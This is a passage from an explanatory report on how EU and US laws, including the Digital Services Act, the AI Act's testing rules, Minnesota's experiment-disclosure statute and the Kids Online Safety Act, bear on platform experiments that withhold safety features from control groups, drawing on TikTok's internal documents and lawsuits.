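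TikTok's assessment, for example, presents its screen time tools as a key safety measure. According to the internal documents, the company's leaders would approve such tools only if they cut time on the app by no more than 5 percent, and staff tracked this limit as a guardrail metric. For the heaviest teenage users, who spend more than four hours a day on TikTok, 5 percent is about 12 minutes. TikTok tested a 60-minute prompt that reduced average use by about 1.4 percent, well within the limit.

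The documents also show that defaults mattered. Between 77 and 91 percent of US users kept TikTok's default screen time reminders on, but only 1.5 percent turned on optional screen time breaks. More than 90 percent of users who saw a "take a break" reminder skipped it in less than five seconds. Regulators need figures like these to judge whether a tool protects users.

The institute acknowledges that most of the released documents relate to the plaintiffs' arguments, and that the companies have not had a full opportunity to present other evidence. That is a good reason to be cautious about inferring TikTok's motives from the documents, but it doesn't explain why the EU assessments, which the companies wrote themselves, contain so few results.

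Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets EU regulators go beyond the published versions and require a very large platform to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. It also lets outside researchers request internal data through a national regulator, which for TikTok and Meta is Ireland's. The Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a supplementary law that took effect on October 29, 2025. The act's preamble lists A/B test results among the examples of data researchers can request.

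To get the data, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, study systemic risks in the EU and publish their findings free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security. This could let outsiders examine a holdout without waiting for a lawsuit. But researchers have to know enough about a test to request its data, and the EU does not require platforms to publish a list of their experiments.

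### Consent under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the rules closest to those of medical research. Under Articles 60 and 61, a company generally needs people's informed consent to test a high-risk AI system on them in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must give special protection to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

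A national authority has to approve the plan, although its silence for 30 days generally counts as approval. The test can last up to six months and may be extended for another six. The company registers it in an EU database, but the public can see the entry only if the company agrees.

Few of the tests discussed so far would fall under these rules. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, school admissions, credit and policing, but a video feed or a chatbot's self-harm filter would not normally qualify. The rules also apply before a system goes on the market, whereas a holdout usually involves a service people already use. A separate part of the act covers general-purpose models, and its voluntary code of practice mentions staged access.

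The act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these testing rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay did not cover the testing rules, which are in a different chapter.

### Minnesota's list of experiments

Unlike the EU, Minnesota requires social platforms to disclose large experiments publicly. Since July 1, 2025, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (Minnesota Legislature, 2025) has required a platform to describe on its website every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions it compared and certain results. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *Scope; Exclusions*, this applies to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot,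 because the Minnesota Legislature's (2024) definition of a social platform depends on users creating and sharing content.

The law lets a platform run any experiment as long as the platform describes it. If TikTok ran its holdout again today, it would have to disclose that one group had no filter. But it would be required to publish results only for content that users call high or low quality, content that does or doesn't match their stated preferences, and content that breaks the platform's rules. The disclosure might therefore omit results for most of the videos that the filter was meant to space out, because they broke no rules.

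The law doesn't require companies to disclose a test's effect on daily users or revenue, the number of minors in each group, or the reason for the test. It also sets no deadline for describing an experiment, so a company might argue that it could wait until a year-long holdout ended. Researchers could still use the disclosure then, but it would come too late to help anyone in the control group.

NetChoice (2025), a trade group for technology companies, sued on June 30, 2025, the day before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak, that it takes their trade secrets without compensation, and that it burdens business far beyond Minnesota. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, said that companies had long tested addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". Paul Taske, a lawyer at NetChoice, told The Minnesota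 Star Tribune (*‘Speech-police regime’*, 2025) that publishing details of algorithms could help bad actors.

Taske's concern is reasonable for the parts of the law about how platforms rank posts, since spammers could exploit those details. It is much weaker for experiments that have ended, because an abuser can't use a description of a past control group to find out which accounts lack a filter now.

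Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) lists the case before Judge Nancy Brasel in federal court. A lawsuit doesn't by itself suspend a law, and the legislature kept the experiment clause when it amended the section in 2026. Starting in July 2027, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* will also require platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages.

The 2026 act also requires some protections for children aged 15 and under. Platforms must give them the most private settings and may not show them autoplay video, endless scrolling or feeds based on their personal information. A company can't lawfully withhold these protections from a control group of children. Families can sue, and those who prove a knowing or reckless violation receive at least $10,000. Deliberately withholding the protections from 1,000 children could therefore cost a company $10 million or more if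 all their families sued and won.

### Telling users that they are protected

US states also have general consumer protection laws against deceptive business practices. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their decisions. These laws don't require a company to announce an A/B test. Whether withholding a protection is deceptive depends largely on what the company has told the public about that protection.

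TikTok's 2021 announcement that it was testing ways to avoid runs of similar videos was true, though Senator Blackburn's office criticizes the company for not disclosing the control group. If a company says it has given everyone a filter but withholds it from a tenth of users for a test, the statement is false. The case that a company deceived users is even stronger if it tells a user that a safety tool has worked when it hasn't, as New York alleges TikTok did.

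This gives companies a reason to say as little as possible. A company that never mentions its new filter is harder to sue for deception than one that advertises the filter but leaves some users out. A company that advertises the filter could avoid the problem by saying in the announcement that some users will get it later, and when.

A state may also argue that a holdout is unfair, even if the company said nothing false. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. People who don't know that a filter exists can do little to avoid going without it. The state would have more trouble proving the injury, because it would need evidence of how much the filter helps, which the company usually has.

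More than a dozen states have sued TikTok over harm to young users and misleading statements about safety, according to Claims Journal. In Minnesota's case, Judge Rachna Sullivan heard TikTok's request to dismiss the claims in December 2025, according to the Minnesota District Court's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*. She rejected the request in full, finding that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred any of the state's claims. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026) says that the state will now seek discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

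The judge did not decide whether Minnesota's allegations are true. But discovery may reveal experiments that no law requires a company to publish. Even when a state obtains test results, the public may not see them until a judge unseals them or, as with TikTok's review of the New York teenager's account, a journalist finds them.

### A duty of care

The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill by Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors' mental health, including anxiety, depression and compulsive use. The version they reintroduced in 2025 would also make large platforms publish yearly reports, based on independent audits, about risks to minors and the measures against them. A platform could describe a protection in its report without revealing that a control group lacked it.

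The bill died in the House of Representatives in 2024. On August 5, 2026, the day after the Businessweek report on TikTok's holdout, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced the revived version. The House had passed its own bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, in June. Carville reported that the House bill includes most of the Senate bill and adds rules for AI chatbots and video games, but leaves out the duty of care because of First Amendment concerns.

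Blackburn told Carville that the duty would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. Companies would find it harder to justify withholding a filter from minors to measure daily use. But reasonable care doesn't rule out every control group. If a company had serious evidence that a filter might backfire, it could argue that a short trial was more careful than giving the filter to every child. A court would have to decide whether the company was uncertain about which version was better for children, much as an ethics board does in a medical trial.

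In December 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an Arkansas law that prohibited platforms from using features they know can have harmful effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the judge found the law restricted too much protected speech. A federal duty of care could face the same serious constitutional objection, especially if it led platforms to show minors fewer lawful videos about sadness or depression. A company would have a weaker free speech argument for a holdout, since it has already chosen to show most users a different feed and is deciding only who has to wait.
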